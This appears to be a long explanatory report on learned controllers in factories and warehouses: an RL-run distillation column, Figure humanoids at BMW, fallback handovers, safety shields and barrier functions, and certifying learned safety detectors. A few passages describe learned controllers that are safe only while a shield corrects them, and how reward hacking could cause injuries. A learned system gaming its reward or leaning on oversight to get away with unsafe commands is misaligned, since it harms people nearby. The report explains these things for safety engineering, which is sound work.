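A learned controller can injure someone without reward hacking. The arm may hit a person because its camera failed to detect them, or engineers may have trained the controller only to copy demonstrations, which leaves no reward to exploit. To attribute an injury to reward hacking, investigators would need the reward used in training, the software and the sensor data. They could then test whether the harmful movement scored better than a safe one and whether training had made it more common. The accident records discussed earlier rarely identify even the type of controller, so they cannot be used to confirm or rule out reward hacking.

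## Where do learned controllers run factory equipment, and what happens when they must be switched off?

In late 2026, a learned controller runs a distillation column in Japan as part of normal production, and warehouses use robot arms that choose how to grasp objects. Humanoid robots in car plants are mostly still being tested. Cutting the power is not enough to switch any of these off safely, because the column needs another controller to take over, the arm may drop what it is carrying, and a humanoid needs working motors to stay upright.

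### A distillation column in Japan

Distillation separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Heat at the bottom of a tall column boils off the lighter components, which rise and condense near the top, while the heavier ones collect at the base. An operator or a controller has to keep adjusting the valves so that the product stays pure and the base neither overfills nor runs dry.

The chemical company JSR let a learned controller run a plant continuously for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Yokogawa (2022), the control equipment maker that developed the algorithm with a Japanese research institute, says it needs only a limited number of learning trials despite the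 many sensors and valves. Limiting trials is important in a chemical plant because a bad one can spoil a batch or cause greater harm.

Staff had previously set some valves by hand because the plant's conventional controllers could not control them. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* reports that the learned controller maintained product quality and liquid levels while using as much waste heat as possible.

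After the trial, the controller ran the column for almost a year, and in March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it, as Yokogawa (2023) announced. Yokogawa's later article *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller's use as ordinary operation. These accounts come from the supplier and its customer, and they cover one column. They are good evidence that learned control can last in production, but they don't show how widely the chemical industry uses it.

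The learned controller sets how far certain valves open. Chemical plants normally have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, that shuts off heat or feed when a pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. They also have relief valves, which open under pressure alone. The learned controller can't override the safety system or the relief valves. These limits would still apply if the controller's reward left out something like valve wear, but they wouldn't prevent the wear.

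### Handing the column back

Suppose a sensor fails and the operators no longer trust the learned controller. If they freeze every valve in place, the process keeps running. If 10 cubic metres an hour flow into the base of the column, 9 flow out and there is room for another half a cubic metre, the base overfills in 30 minutes. A full shutdown avoids that, but it has its own procedure, in which cooling must continue after the heat is off, and the plant loses production until the column is running steadily again.

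The usual answer is to hand over to a conventional controller, which compares one measurement with a target and adjusts one valve. In a common form, the valve opening is

u = K × e + I,

where e is how far the level is above its target, K sets how strongly the controller reacts, and I is a correction that builds up slowly for as long as an error persists.

The handover can itself cause a disturbance. Suppose the learned controller has left the outlet valve 62% open, the level is 3 points too high and K is 2. The first term is then 6, so I has to start at 56 to keep the valve where it is. If I is still 40 from the last time the conventional controller ran, the valve jumps to 46%, closing partway just when the column needs to drain. Engineers prevent this by continually updating I while the learned controller is running, a technique known as bumpless transfer.

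A smooth handover doesn't help if the conventional controller can't manage the situation it takes over. At JSR, people had turned the valves by hand because conventional control was not good enough, and the older controllers haven't improved since. The fallback may therefore have to run the column at an easier setting, with less waste heat and more purchased steam. An optimising controller may also operate closer to the limits than a conventional one would, just as the fastest robot motion uses up any reserve. The handover then has to happen early, while the fallback can still bring the column to its easier setting. If the fallback is a person, they may not have worked the valves for a year.

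### Arms that choose their own grasp

Robot arms that use trained models are in commercial use in warehouses that handle many different items. The model's role is often limited. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes a common arrangement in which a trained model selects an action from camera images and other measurements, and a controller turns that action into motor commands. The model might choose which item to pick up and where to grip it, but it cannot override safety-rated limits on joint angles, speed and reach if a separate safety controller enforces them.

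The model also takes time to compute. If it needs 0.2 seconds, an item on a conveyor moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres before the model responds. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can carry out one sequence of actions while it computes the next, but its designers must then decide when a new image should cancel the old sequence. A safety controller can stop the arm without waiting for the model.

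Stopping the arm doesn't necessarily secure the load, however. A suction gripper holds with a force of

F = Δp × A,

where Δp is the difference between the air pressure outside and inside the cups and A is their total area. With 40 square centimetres of cup and a difference of 60 kilopascals, the force is 240 newtons, easily enough for a 10-kilogram box that weighs 98. If the pump loses power, air leaks in. Suppose the pressure difference halves every second. It then falls below the 24.5 kilopascals needed to hold the box after 1.3 seconds. A box that drops from 1.5 metres hits the floor, or a foot, with 147 joules, more than twice the energy of the fast-moving palletising arm in the earlier example.

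A reserve tank or a valve that traps the vacuum can keep the gripper holding its load for a while after the vacuum supply stops. Engineers can also wire the cell so that a protective stop removes power from the arm's motors but leaves the gripper's supply on. This wiring works for ordinary stops but not for a power cut, so people should still stay out from under the load.

Gripping jaws closed by a spring keep hold of a box when the power fails, but they also keep hold of a trapped hand. Jaws that open without power release both. The choice depends on which accident is more likely and more serious in that cell, and it is best not to rely on the learned model to recognise what is in the jaws. Gao and colleagues point out that a gripper can be closed without having a secure grasp. In their example, a gripper closes without securing a cup, possibly because the position was outdated, the grasp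 was unsuitable or the movement came too late.

A failed grasp can also leave the robot unable to continue. Someone then has to go into its work area and fix the problem, which is what many of the people killed by ordinary robots were doing. A learned arm could therefore make a warehouse safer if it handles awkward items with few stoppages, or more dangerous if it gets stuck twice an hour, even if it never moves too fast.

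### Humanoids at BMW

The best-known humanoid deployment in a car plant is at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02, a robot built by the Californian company Figure AI, placed sheet-metal parts ready for welding. Humanoid.guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics* lists Figure's own numbers: 11 months, more than 1,250 running hours, over 90,000 parts and more than 30,000 cars. The robot reportedly worked ten-hour shifts every weekday. Its targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, more than 99% of parts placed correctly per shift, and no human intervention.

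At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours of running time is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays. The full shifts may have begun partway through the project, or the running time may leave out waiting. The robot handled about 72 parts an hour, or 720 a shift, so it could misplace seven parts a shift and still meet the 99% target. A person may have to fix each one.

The number of robots was smaller than the publicity suggested. A Fortune article questioned Figure's account of the project in April 2025 (Del Rey, 2025). Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, had spoken of a fleet. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026) summarises a later Forbes profile in which BMW said that one robot worked while a second stood by to take over during charging. In June 2026 Figure released a video showing four robots at the plant. According to BMW, only one of them did the work, and Figure had sent five to ten employees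 to support the filming. BMW does confirm the roughly 90,000 parts, so the robot did real production work, though on a very small scale.

The successor, Figure 03, moved to a different job. Torka, of BMW's press office, describes it as sequencing in logistics, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW Group also announced a pilot at its plant in Leipzig, Germany. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the robot there, Hexagon's AEON, moves on wheels, takes interchangeable grippers and is meant for battery and component production. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) described the work at both plants as testing, which still seems accurate.

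Figure's robots run a learned model called Helix. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Helix identifies objects, plans sequences of movements and carries them out, using one onboard chip for planning and another for real-time control. It therefore controls more of the robot's behaviour than a learned model that only chooses how an arm grasps an object. Helix is much less reliable in unfamiliar places than a narrow factory job would suggest. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that a recent version completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in homes where it had not trained.

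### How much do 1,250 hours prove?

BMW Group concluded from the pilot that humanoids can safely perform precise, repeatable work under real production conditions. Suppose that this means the robot had no dangerous failure at all. If such failures occur at random, at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−λt).

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λ = 3/t. For the pilot's 1,250 hours, that rate is one dangerous failure every 417 hours, and the pilot can't rule out any lower rate with 95% confidence. Performance Level d, the usual default for a robot's protective stop, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this through running time alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

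Adcock has said that Figure has well over a thousand robots on its campus. A thousand robots running around the clock would need 18 weeks to reach 3 million hours. But Sacra reports that Figure sends its robots new software every week, so they would finish such a test on roughly their eighteenth version. Hours run on the first version would be weak evidence about the last unless someone had shown that the changes didn't matter. The stop function therefore belongs in the separate safety controller, but it is not obvious what that function should do in a humanoid.

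### When cutting the power makes it fall

A broken cable in the safety circuit stops a fixed arm, but it can cause a humanoid that balances actively to fall on someone.

To get an idea of the danger, treat the robot as a stiff rod of length L = 1.7 metres and mass m = 60 kilograms that tips over around its feet. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, which releases

m g L / 2 = 60 × 9.81 × 0.85 = 500 joules.

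That is eight times the energy of the fast palletising arm. Since a rod turning about one end has a rotational energy of m L² ω² / 6, where ω is its turning speed, the head reaches the floor at

v = ω L = √(3 g L) = 7.1 metres per second.

A real robot with limp joints would probably crumple at the knees and hit less hard, so this is a pessimistic case. It does not include anything the robot is carrying.

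The rod also takes about 1.55 seconds to fall to the floor from a lean of 2 degrees, and it can land in any direction. Someone approaching at the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that time. To be sure of staying clear, that person would have to be at least 4.2 metres away when the power went off, before any allowance for reaction time or measurement errors. For the robot arm in the earlier calculation, the distance was 1.09 metres.

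A humanoid can stop more gently by freezing its arms while it keeps balancing, much as a robot arm can stop with its motors still powered to hold its position. It can also kneel or sit down before switching off. Both methods require the leg motors, balance sensors, battery and balancing software to keep working during the emergency that triggered the stop.

This makes the reliability calculation much harder. A humanoid with six joints in each leg has 12 drives that it may need to stay upright. If the failure of any one of them causes a fall, and each fails as often as the drives in the palletising cell, they add up to

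12 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is only good enough for PL c, and the sensors, battery and software come on top. A design that can stay up with one weak joint would do better. If the balancing software is itself a learned controller, the safety function also depends on the component that it was supposed to keep in check.

A fence solves most of this problem because, with people far enough away, a fall damages only the robot and the floor, and cutting the power is again a reasonable response to an open gate. But companies want humanoids largely because they could work in spaces laid out for people, and fencing them off loses much of that advantage. Soft coverings, which BMW lists among Figure 03's new features, may reduce injuries from light contact, but they can't do much to soften the fall of a 60-kilogram robot.

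### The standard for robots that balance

Existing standards do not fully cover mobile industrial robots with actively controlled stability. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the driverless truck standard excludes such robots, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not apply to industrial settings. The new standard is meant to cover these robots whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else.

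ISO defines a robot with actively controlled stability as one that needs active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. Whether the standard applies therefore depends on how a robot balances, not on whether it is called "humanoid". It covers a four-legged robot that would topple without power, but not a robot with a human-looking torso on a base that stands by itself. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, robots in places open to the public, and work with dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids. Part 1 covers the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace.

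The definition includes loss of power as a possible source of instability, which means that cutting power, the usual remedy, can itself be a hazard. ISO's public summary does not specify how such a robot must stop. Novanta, a component supplier, takes part in the drafting. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) calls designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability a unique challenge, and says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers find the technical means. One manufacturer could then make its robot kneel, while another could give its robot a wider base. The factory that buys the robot would also have more to check, because "does not fall on people" is harder to test than a required stopping time.

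The standard is still a draft. The Serbian standards catalogue entry *ISO/WD 25785-1*, from ISS, shows a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation. No later stage appears to be public. The German standards body DIN says work on a European version began in January 2026. Novanta gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, and a wider ISO vote and final approval are still to come, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Until then, companies that put balancing robots on a factory floor have to use general machinery standards to work out the risks of a fall themselves.

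### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* dates the firing to September 2025 and reports his allegation that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

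Gruendel also alleges that he wrote a detailed safety roadmap before a funding round and that executives then "gutted" it (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). Citing the Forbes profile, 周 adds that Adcock had asked Gruendel what it would take to put robots into homes. Gruendel says the roadmap he wrote in response focused on detecting nearby objects so that the robot would not hit people or other living things, and that Adcock stopped answering messages about it.

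Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court, according to Notebookcheck. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. As of early December 2026, his claims had not gone to trial, and no ruling on them appears to be public.

Most fenced industrial arms could also fracture a skull, but the claim that Figure's robots could do so matters more because the company wants to put them in homes and shared workspaces. The alleged changes to the roadmap are more relevant than the robot's strength to whether Figure had adequate protection against such an impact.

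The trial may not settle how dangerous Figure's robots are. According to the law firm DDG, the suit includes a claim of wrongful termination in violation of public policy, and its grounds are together meant to link Gruendel's dismissal to his safety disclosures. A jury would not need to assess the danger to find that Figure punished him for speaking up, and it could find that Figure had other reasons to dismiss him even if his warnings were correct. The roadmap and any test results behind it would probably reveal more about the robots than the verdict, if they become public during the case.

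## How can a learned controller be held within proven limits?

One way to use a learned controller safely is to let it act only while a simple, trusted controller could still bring the machine to a safe state. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an "invariably safe state", and for most robot arms it is a complete stop. Engineers can often prove that a brake will stop an arm within a certain distance, even though they can't predict everything the learned controller will do. The safety proof covers only the trusted controller and the rule for switching to it, so it does not depend on how good the learned controller is.

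A run-time check that applies such a rule is called a shield, or safety filter. Unlike a light curtain, which triggers a stop at a fixed distance whatever the arm is doing, a shield repeats its calculation before every command, using the current positions and speeds. It can therefore let the arm keep working in many situations where a fixed distance would stop it, but engineers have to rely on a more complicated calculation with more assumptions.

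### Keeping a way to stop

Suppose an arm moves straight towards a boundary 0.5 metres away that it must not cross. It brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The shield checks the motion every 0.05 seconds, so an approved command runs for that long before braking can begin. At speed v, the arm covers 0.05v in that time and v²/8 while braking. It stays behind the boundary if

0.05v + v²/8 ≤ 0.5,

which gives a highest safe speed of about 1.8 metres per second.

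If the learned controller commands 2.0 metres per second, the arm would need 0.60 metres to complete the next step and then brake to a stop, so the shield rejects the command. At 1.5 metres per second it needs 0.356 metres, and the shield approves. One step later the arm has 0.425 metres left, so the shield approves the same speed again. After another step it has 0.35 metres, slightly less than the 0.356 it needs, so the shield brakes. Braking from 1.5 metres per second takes 0.28 metres, and the arm stops 7 centimetres short of the boundary. The arm still had room to stop because the shield had approved the previous command only after confirming that the arm could brake afterwards.

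### A shield for an arm beside a person

The same reasoning works for a moving person if the shield replaces the boundary with every place the person could reach before the arm stops. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a shield for a simulated six-joint arm on a workbench. The learned controller chooses a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds:

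1. A conventional planner turns the learned controller's target into an intended trajectory, which specifies the arm's position and speed at each moment.
2. The shield takes the next 4-millisecond piece of this trajectory and appends a stopping trajectory, which brakes the arm along the same path as hard as the manufacturer allows.
3. The shield calculates every place that the arm and the person could occupy until the arm is at rest. Engineers derive these regions from reachable sets, the sets of all states a system could get into within a given time.
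4. If the two regions never overlap, the arm executes the 4-millisecond piece. Otherwise it follows the last stopping trajectory that passed the check.

The shield calculates the person's region from measured positions with a known maximum error, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, the speed that the light-curtain standard uses for a reaching hand. It encloses limbs and robot links in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap. A check takes about half a millisecond on average.

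The harder the arm brakes, the smaller the region a person could reach before it stops. A robot joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs at least 0.2 seconds to stop at the emergency limit of 10 radians per second squared, and in that time a person's wrist could move 40 centimetres in any direction. At the gentler limit for normal motion, stopping would take at least a second and the wrist could move up to 2 metres, so the arm could hardly move with anybody nearby.

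Thumm and Althoff prove safety by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe. It executes a piece of its trajectory only if a verified stop can follow, and that stop would leave it at rest again, so the arm always has a verified way to stop. This proves that the arm will be at rest before any contact, although a person can still walk into it.

### Results in simulation

The researchers tested the shield with a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to the bench and works there with a wrench. They varied the person's position and timing, but the recorded person never reacted to the arm.

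In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. Without a shield, it hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, the moving arm never hit the person. The arm reached the goal in about 65% of episodes both with and without the shield. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

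In another experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded controller still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training. It never learned to get around the person, but the shielded one did. A collision ended the episode, so the shield also gave the controller more time to learn in each one.

Frequent emergency braking strains the hardware and disturbs people nearby. In the 2023 follow-up, Thumm and colleagues therefore checked each whole action before it started. If an action could trigger a stop, their program either tried random alternatives until one passed or looked for a safe target close to the original one. In a simulated task beside a person, the basic shield intervened in 2.5% of the controller's steps, and either method reduced this to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and using a nearby target reduced it only slightly.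 The team also ran the controllers on a physical arm next to a person.

### Control barrier functions

The basic shield either passes the learned command or brakes. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a formula h(x) that measures how much margin a machine in state x has left. It is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The shield requires that

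ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the machine may use it up.

If h is the distance to a post and α is 2 per second, an arm half a metre away may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 10 centimetres it may approach at 0.2, and at the post not at all. Even if the arm always uses its full allowance, the distance shrinks as

h(t) = 0.5 × e^(−2t),

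which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

The shield then looks for the command u that differs least from the learned command u_L:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

Suppose the arm is half a metre from the post and the learned controller commands 1.5 metres per second towards it and 0.5 sideways. The shield lowers the approach speed to 1.0 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm approaches more slowly and veers to one side. A command that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the method as computationally fast and minimally invasive, which explains much of its popularity.

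The proof holds only if the machine is physically able to do what the condition requires. With α = 10, an arm 10 centimetres from the post is still allowed to approach at 1 metre per second. An arm that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the post even if it had obeyed the formula until it began to brake. Engineers can choose a smaller α, or define h as the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, as in the first example.

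### Why a penalty in training is not enough

Instead of checking commands while the machine runs, engineers can train the controller to avoid violations. A common method replaces the reward r with

r − βc,

where c is 1 for a step that breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and β is the size of the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning is a related method that sets a ceiling on the average number of violations and adjusts the penalty automatically during training.

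Both methods control violations only on average. Suppose training lowers violations to one in a thousand risky movements. An arm that stacks 600 boxes an hour, with one risky movement per box, would still commit a violation about every 100 minutes, and neither method would identify the dangerous movement beforehand. The controller also has to commit violations to learn from them, which is acceptable in simulation but not beside a person.

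*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared penalties with a shield on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. With neither, the drone broke a limit in 83% of training steps. The most effective penalty reduced this to 67%, and a shield reduced it to 0.2%. The rates without a shield are high partly because the position limits cut off the edges of the figure that the drone was rewarded for following, a conflict that a penalty is supposed to resolve but mostly didn't here.

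Thumm and Althoff tried a large collision penalty on robot arms and saw no useful improvement there either. In a simulated driving task, Thumm and colleagues penalised the controller whenever the shield intervened. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions, while a penalty of 0.1 made the controller avoid them at the expense of its task.

Some shields also allow some risk. Those in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) block any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold such as 1% or 0.1%. In a simulated world with lava, agents trained with these shields committed a few violations. The unshielded agent committed violations throughout training but eventually earned a reasonable reward, so the problem would not have been clear from its reward alone.

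### Shields on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs arm movements. Since 2025, several teams have added shields to such models without retraining them. The shield needs a geometric description of the obstacles, which it has to get from cameras.

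Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, used a second AI model to name the object most likely to be in the way. A detector found this object in the image, and depth cameras supplied its shape. The shield enclosed the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids and used a control barrier function to keep them apart. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the shield raised the share without a collision from 17% to 69%. It also raised task success from 58% to 68%, because the unshielded arm often knocked things over and then couldn't reach its target.

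The proof rules out collisions between the gripper and an obstacle, provided that the ellipsoids enclose both. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions that still occurred mainly to perception errors, such as picking the wrong object or underestimating its size. The rest of the arm was unprotected and sometimes hit things too.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked obstacles as they moved. Across six simulated conditions, the average share of episodes in which the obstacle was disturbed fell from 66% to 27%, while task success stayed just over 60%. In physical tests with a bottle or box in the way, a small arm made contact in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

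Better cameras would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the obstacle moved farthest, the shield failed in 22% of episodes, and it still failed in 18% when given the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The rest may come from the unprotected upper arm, the delay between commands, and an approximation in how the shield predicts the forearm's motion. The test was also strict, counting any displacement of more than a millimetre as a collision. Across the six conditions, the arm had touched the obstacle in only about half of the shielded episodes that counted as collisions.

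Agarwal says that these results are empirical and that the formal guarantee doesn't cover the system as deployed. If the optimisation finds no command that satisfies all the conditions, the program executes the learned controller's original command. This reverses the trusted-fallback design, because the learned controller stays in control when the shield has found no safe command. A factory version would instead need to stop the arm or switch to another manoeuvre that engineers had verified in advance.

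### Slow down or go around?

A shield can prevent every collision and still leave the robot unable to complete its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle in the path of a physical arm that had to put a sponge into a basket. They ran 20 trials for each combination of training and shield. The results for π0.5, one of their two models, were as follows.

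| Training demonstrations | Shield | No collision | Task done without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | On | 100% | 5% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | On | 100% | 65% |
| Various ways around an obstacle | On | 100% | 75% |

The model had learned by copying demonstrations that all took much the same route. When the shield pushed the arm off that route, the cameras showed scenes unlike any in the training data, and the model's commands became unreliable. Varied demonstrations solved much of the problem with the same amount of data. The shield was still needed, because with it switched off, the two models trained on varied paths avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of trials, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

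Across both models and both tasks in the study, the shielded arm had no collisions in 240 trials with familiar obstacles. By the same reasoning as for the BMW pilot, this rules out a collision rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the shield works on a table with one stationary obstacle, but it falls far short of showing the reliability that a safety function needs.

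In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with a shield that slows or stops the arm but never changes the path the learned controller has chosen. Like the 2022 shield, it uses reachable sets. They tested it on a physical arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took some of them away, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face.

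Without the shield, the arm violated the safety rule 56% of the time. A violation meant that the arm could have made contact with more energy than the rule allowed, not that it hit anyone. With the shield there were no violations, and task success was about 80% with or without it. For the sorting task, the team also tried a control barrier function, which pushed the arm away from the person's hand. Success was only 43% with this method, because the arm often ended up in positions from which the learned controller couldn't recover.

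Braking on the path works well for people because they usually move on. It doesn't work for a fixed obstacle such as a post, because the arm would stop in front of it and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. A cell with both people and fixed obstacles could brake for people and use a planner or varied training to get around the fixed objects.

### What the proofs assume

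Each of these proofs shows that if its assumptions hold, the arm will not hit anyone while moving, so a factory has to check that those assumptions hold.

One assumption is how fast people can move. As with a light curtain, someone who moves faster than assumed can reach the arm before it stops. Engineers can assume a higher speed, but this enlarges the reachable region for everyone, including people who are standing still.

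The sensors have to detect everyone within range, with an error no larger than the assumed maximum. A person hidden behind a stack of boxes has no reachable set unless the shield treats hidden areas as possibly occupied. In Thumm and colleagues' simulated driving task, one obstacle could hide another from the robot's distance sensor. Allowing for hidden obstacles would have made the shield more restrictive, so they gave it the exact position of every obstacle, which is not possible in a factory.

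The machine also has to move as the model predicts. In the first example, suppose worn brakes manage only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. An arm that the shield has approved at 1.8 metres per second then overshoots the boundary by about 14 centimetres. The 2022 proof assumes that the arm follows its trajectory exactly, while Römer and colleagues allow for a limited error. That limit can be hard to set. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues moved from simulation to a real drone, the largest error they measured was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the limit at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. This was reasonable for an experiment, but the drone had already exceeded the assumed limit before the test flights began.

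The fallback must also be safe. A stopped arm can keep someone pinned, as in the 1984 accident, and a humanoid or a distillation column may have no simple resting state. Stopping was also a problem in the simulated driving task, where the robot had to press the correct button. The correct button could change the moment it was pressed, so a robot that had stopped on it was then breaking the rules. The researchers left buttons out of the shield. Constrained reinforcement learning, which provides no guarantees, reduced wrong presses considerably.

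### Too many stops, and the wrong object

Cautious assumptions make a shield stop the arm more often, and even a shield that never let the arm move would satisfy the proof. Some jobs, such as handing over objects, require contact, so the arm cannot always stop first. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of simulated tasks for people and robots, therefore adds a second mode for handovers, in which the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch anyone. This is far below the 130 millimetres per second calculated earlier for a trapped hand, so a better model of contact could probably allow more speed. Unnecessary stops can also reduce safety by giving workers a reason to bypass the shield, as they bypass gate interlocks.

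A shield checks only what its formula describes, so it does not prevent wrong-object failures like those in the drawer experiment. It can also guard the wrong object. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, Agarwal found that the AI model had named a plausible but incorrect object, so the shield left the real hazard unprotected. The overall collision rate did not reveal these errors.

Researchers are trying to extend shields to harms that are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trained a barrier function on camera images so that a physical arm would not spill the contents of a bag. Without the shield, the arm spilled them every time. But here a trained model computes the margin h, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's classification of spills and its predictions of what leads to them.

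### Controllers that come to rely on their shield

If a controller trains with a shield, it may never learn to be safe without one. Suppose the controller commands full speed towards the boundary and the shield reduces this to a safe speed. The arm arrives quickly and unharmed, and the controller receives the full reward for a command that would have caused a collision without the shield. Training won't discourage such commands unless the reward penalises them.

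Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested controllers on a simulated drone with and without a shield, scoring a perfect flight at 250. A controller trained with the shield and a small penalty for corrections scored 213 with the shield and 11 without it. A controller trained with a penalty a hundred times larger scored 211 in both cases. Every controller still broke the limits without the shield, so a good score did not mean safe flight.

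A penalty doesn't always help this much. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a version of the computer game Snake. Those trained with a shield played worse without it than agents that had never had one, even when they had lost 100 points for each blocked move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents relied too much on a shield that was suddenly switched off. It proposes removing the shield gradually, so that the agent begins to experience the consequences of its unsafe actions. This suits simulations and tasks where the shield prevents only minor losses, but not a robot arm beside a person.

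A controller's reliance on its shield does no harm as long as the shield keeps working. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained inside a shield can, in the long run, perform as well as any safe controller. The proof requires that the shield prevent every violation, restrict the controller no more than necessary, and remain in place after training. Adding a shield only after training can reduce performance. The drone trained without a shield or penalty scored 222 on its own but 200 with a shield added, partly because it kept pushing against the limits and being corrected, which made its flight jerky.

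Engineers who train with a shield should treat it as a permanent part of the machine. They can measure how much the controller relies on it by switching it off in simulation and counting the violations. The real arm should stop whenever the shield does not return a result in time, because the learned controller may be most dangerous when nothing is correcting it.

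## May a learned component carry a safety function, and what does the law require?

Several of the shields described above rely on a camera and a trained detector to locate people and objects. If the detector misses someone, the shield does not protect that person, so the detector is part of the safety function. Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids using a learned component this way outright. From January 2027, however, the EU will require an independent body to assess such components. Engineers have not yet agreed on a method for showing that one is reliable enough.

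### Controller or safeguard?

A learned task controller can be unreliable without being especially dangerous, because an ordinary gate switch and safety controller can stop the arm regardless of the neural network's output.

A learned safety component has to detect the danger itself. For example, a camera system might watch the palletising cell and stop the arm when it recognises a person. If it fails to recognise someone and the cell has no other safeguard, the arm keeps moving.

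Such a system is attractive because conventional sensors can't tell people from boxes. A light curtain across the conveyor opening would stop the arm for every box, so engineers have to suspend the curtain while a box passes. A trained camera could let boxes through and stop the arm only for people. It could also check for anyone still inside before a restart like the one at Ottogi. But it would have to tell people from boxes correctly every time. The victim of the 2023 death in Goseong was apparently carrying a box, and a detector trained mostly on people with empty hands could get that case wrong.

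Some components do both jobs, such as the learned balancing software of a humanoid that has to stay upright in order to stop safely.

### Three million hours without a miss

Performance Level d allows a safeguard less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the same calculation as for the BMW pilot, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one camera system or 3.4 years for a hundred. If one such failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

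Engineers can speed this up by staging the dangerous situation. If someone enters the palletising cell three times an hour, the detector may miss at most one entry in 3 million, and the test needs 9 million entries without a miss. With actors walking in every ten seconds, day and night, the test would take almost three years. Testing with recorded or simulated images is faster, but the images may not resemble the factory.

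The test hours also have to be representative. Suppose in one entry out of 10,000, the person is bent over behind a stack of boxes, and the detector always misses people in that position. At three entries an hour, it misses someone about every 3,300 hours, which is 300 times the rate PL d allows. If none of the actors bends over behind boxes, even 9 million staged entries won't reveal the problem.

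Taking more pictures doesn't solve this either, because the boxes hide the bent-over person in every picture. If the camera had an independent 10% chance of missing a person in each of ten pictures, it would miss them in all ten only once in 10 billion entries, but these misses aren't independent. Two safety channels have the same problem when their failures share a cause.

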